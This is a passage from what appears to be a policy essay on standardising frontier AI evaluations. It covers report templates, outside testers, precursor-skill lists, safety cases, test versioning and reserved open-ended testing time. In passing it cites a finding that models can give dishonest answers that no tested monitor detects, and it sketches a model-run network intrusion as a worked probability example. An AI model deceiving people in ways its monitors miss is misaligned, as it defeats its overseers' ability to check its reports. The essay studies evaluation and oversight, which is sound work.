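None of these points requires a particular set of tasks or a pass mark. The open questions include what evaluators should test first, how much they should disclose, and how to evaluate whole AI systems, including their tools and other software as well as the model. Members had also not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is similar to a threat model.

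The Network considers report templates effective in making evaluations transparent and repeatable, but people at the meeting could not agree on how flexible they should be. A rigid template makes omissions obvious and lets readers compare reports quickly, but it may not suit both a multiple-choice test and a week of red-teaming.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), favours flexibility, arguing that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It also proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. For example, the public might read how many attempts to get round a safeguard succeeded, while the developer would also receive the prompts.

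A possible compromise is a template with a short compulsory core followed by open sections. In the core, every report would give the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the evaluator's financial ties to the developer. In the open sections, the evaluator would describe anything unusual about the method or the model's behaviour. People could still disagree about which items belong in the core, but the disagreement would be limited to a few lines of the template.

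### Testing by outsiders

A reporting rule still leaves developers to run their own tests. Under the proposal mentioned earlier, outside organisations would run the benchmarks instead. A developer would submit its model at least a week before release. The testers would use a common set-up, and also the developer's own if the developer wanted, and publish all the scores at launch. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, but companies could not sit on the testers' boards.

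This would give the developer fewer chances to pick a favourable harness or number of runs. However, the developer would still choose the benchmarks, so it could avoid a test it expected to do badly on. The testers would also have to confirm that the model they received was close to the one the developer released. A week might be enough for most benchmarks, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one on novices and biology.

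The outsiders can have interests of their own. Leicht points out that many evaluation organisations get money from the same funders as groups that campaign for compulsory evaluation, which makes them easy for opponents to attack. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses hired by government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry. This would separate the people who run tests from those who demand them. It would work less well if developers were the main customers, because a strict evaluator might lose business.

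The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues propose would set standards, approve outside evaluators and check their work. Its members would come from universities, civil society, auditors and regulators. If it sat within the EU's scientific panel, its members would have to be independent of industry, although industry experts could still advise it. The main risks are pressure from industry, slow procedures and salaries too low to attract good people. The taskforce might also overlook a danger that its own standard omits, because it would check evaluators against that standard. Critics have a similar fear about the classified American benchmark.

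Academic publishers could also set rules. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that a major machine learning conference should do so. It cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that differences in how researchers measure attacks on models often explain the reported results better than the quality of the attacks does. A conference can act faster than a legislature, but its rules would not apply to system cards that companies publish themselves. Reproducibility also cannot fix a bad measure. The same paper cites a finding that models can give dishonest answers that no tested monitor detects, and repeating the test would produce the same failure.

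### Fixing the list of skills or the method of design

Pistillo proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of precursor capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something very dangerous. He considers these clearer than thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently. Testers could still design their own tests for each skill.

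Such a list could be particularly useful for ruling out a danger. Suppose an attack requires a model to break into a network, avoid detection and take control of a second machine. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the events that it succeeds at each step, then

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) ≤ the smallest of P(*A*), P(*B*) and P(*C*).

If a model's success rates on the three steps of an attack are 30%, 40% and 2%, it can complete the whole attack in at most 2% of attempts. Testers can learn this without building a realistic version of the entire attack. But even a 2% success rate could be dangerous if an attacker can try a hundred times.

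The bound also depends on the steps being necessary and on the tests bringing out the model's full ability. If a human accomplice can take control of the second machine, the 2% bound no longer holds. Pistillo acknowledges that experts might disagree about which skills matter and that the list would need frequent updates. He suggests starting with the parts experts already agree on.

Standards bodies could instead fix how evaluations are designed, as in the AI 200-2 draft mentioned earlier. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation can build an assessment for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) from "events" and "tools", which produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. NIST accepted comments until 6 October and asked, among other things, which kinds of testing the framework did not cover.

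Two hospitals could both follow the framework correctly, with one assessing missed diagnoses and the other assessing leaks of patient records. Each would probably learn more about its own risks than from a general benchmark, but nobody could use the results to decide which hospital's system was safer. The framework also relies on organisations to choose their goals honestly, and a developer that did not want to find a problem could choose goals that avoided it.

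### Safety cases

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "releasing this model to the public is unlikely to cause a catastrophe". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. It might argue that the model cannot carry out a serious attack, or that it can but the safeguards will stop it. A rule can fix the main claim and leave the developer free to support it with benchmarks, red-teaming, staff reports or any other relevant evidence.

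This format makes it harder for a developer to rely on a good score alone, because the developer has to explain how the score supports the claim. It also helps critics find the weakest step in the argument. Pistillo wants companies to prepare safety cases at fixed points, such as before internal deployment and before public release, and to stop if they cannot make a convincing one.

The uncertainty adds up across the steps. Suppose the case depends on five claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Without assuming independence, it is at least

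1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, or 75%.

If one of the five claims is false, the model is not necessarily dangerous, since another safeguard might still work, but the argument no longer shows that it is safe. To be 99% sure that all five are true without assuming they are independent, the developer could allow each only a 0.2% chance of being false. Current tests probably cannot establish that the chance is so low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

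Pistillo reports similar doubts from other researchers, including an estimate that companies had less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases. Some regarded the idea as a "failed experiment". He replied in early 2025, before any leading company had published a comprehensive case, that a clear argument is useful even if it does not inspire complete confidence. This seems right if the developer admits how uncertain it is. But a long document could make weak evidence seem authoritative, especially if nobody independent tries to refute it.

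### Versions, expiry dates and time for open-ended work

The owner of a standard needs a way to change the parts it fixes without confusing readers, and version labels help. Suppose a model scores 60% on version 1 of a hacking test, and its successor scores 55% on version 2. The successor looks worse, but if the old model scores only 50% on version 2, the successor is better. Retesting old models, as METR does, would show this, and readers would know from the version labels not to compare the 60% and 55% directly. Euro NCAP gives a similar warning about its crash ratings.

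If a test expires automatically after a year, or once several models score above 95%, its owner has to show that it is still informative to keep it in use. Paskov and colleagues propose an annual review, which would also be a chance to drop a test but could end with nothing changing. Expiry can leave a period with no test in force, which a developer might welcome. To prevent this, the rule could keep the old test in force until a replacement is ready, but forbid developers from citing it as evidence that a model is safe. Reporting rules need less frequent review because they have no maximum score for models to reach.

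Regulators could also require testers to reserve some of their time for open-ended work. This may make the score on the fixed tasks only slightly less precise. Suppose a team has 20 days and sets aside five. If the number of fixed tasks it can run is proportional to the time left, the standard error of its score rises by a factor of √(20/15) ≈ 1.15, so a margin of error of 7 percentage points becomes about 8.

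In return, the team gets five days to look for surprises. If it would take an examiner ten days on average to find a particular hidden problem, and the chance of finding it is the same each day, the chance of finding it in five days is

1 − *e*^(−5/10) ≈ 39%.

The real trade-off will differ, because fixed tests mainly use computing time and open-ended ones mainly use people's time. Some problems would also take far longer than ten days to find. A developer could waste the reserved days on easy questions, so it should have to keep records of what the examiners tried. But a team that already has a fairly precise score is unlikely to learn much from a few more days on the same test.

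### Comparing the designs

The table gives the likely effect of each design. "Evidence" marks entries supported by cases described earlier, such as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, the training experiment with Chatbot Arena data and the British runs on the live internet. "Argument" marks entries that follow from how the design works but that nobody seems to have tested.

| Design | Comparability | Coverage | Gaming |
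|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Readers can see why scores differ (argument) | Adds no tests but exposes some gaps (argument) | Makes selective reporting harder only if developers must list every test (argument) |
| Common set-up run by outsiders | Better between models (evidence) | Unchanged unless the outsiders add tests (argument) | Limits the choice of harness (argument), but developers can still train for the test (evidence) |
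| List of precursor skills | Somewhat better, although tests may differ (argument) | Shows which listed skills lack tests (evidence, from similar lists of risks) | Harder to train for than fixed questions (argument) |
| Tailored assessment | Poor between organisations (argument) | Better for a particular use (argument) | The organisation can choose easy goals (argument) |
| Safety case | Poor between developers (argument) | Can include any relevant evidence (argument) | The developer can select favourable evidence (argument) |
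| Reserved open-ended time | Poor, because results are hard to repeat (evidence) | Finds unexpected behaviour (evidence) | Harder to prepare for (argument) |

A regulator can combine these approaches. For example, a developer's safety case could include both scores from an outside evaluator's common test set-up and findings from open-ended work, and follow a shared standard in reporting all the tests. The main constraint is the time available before release.
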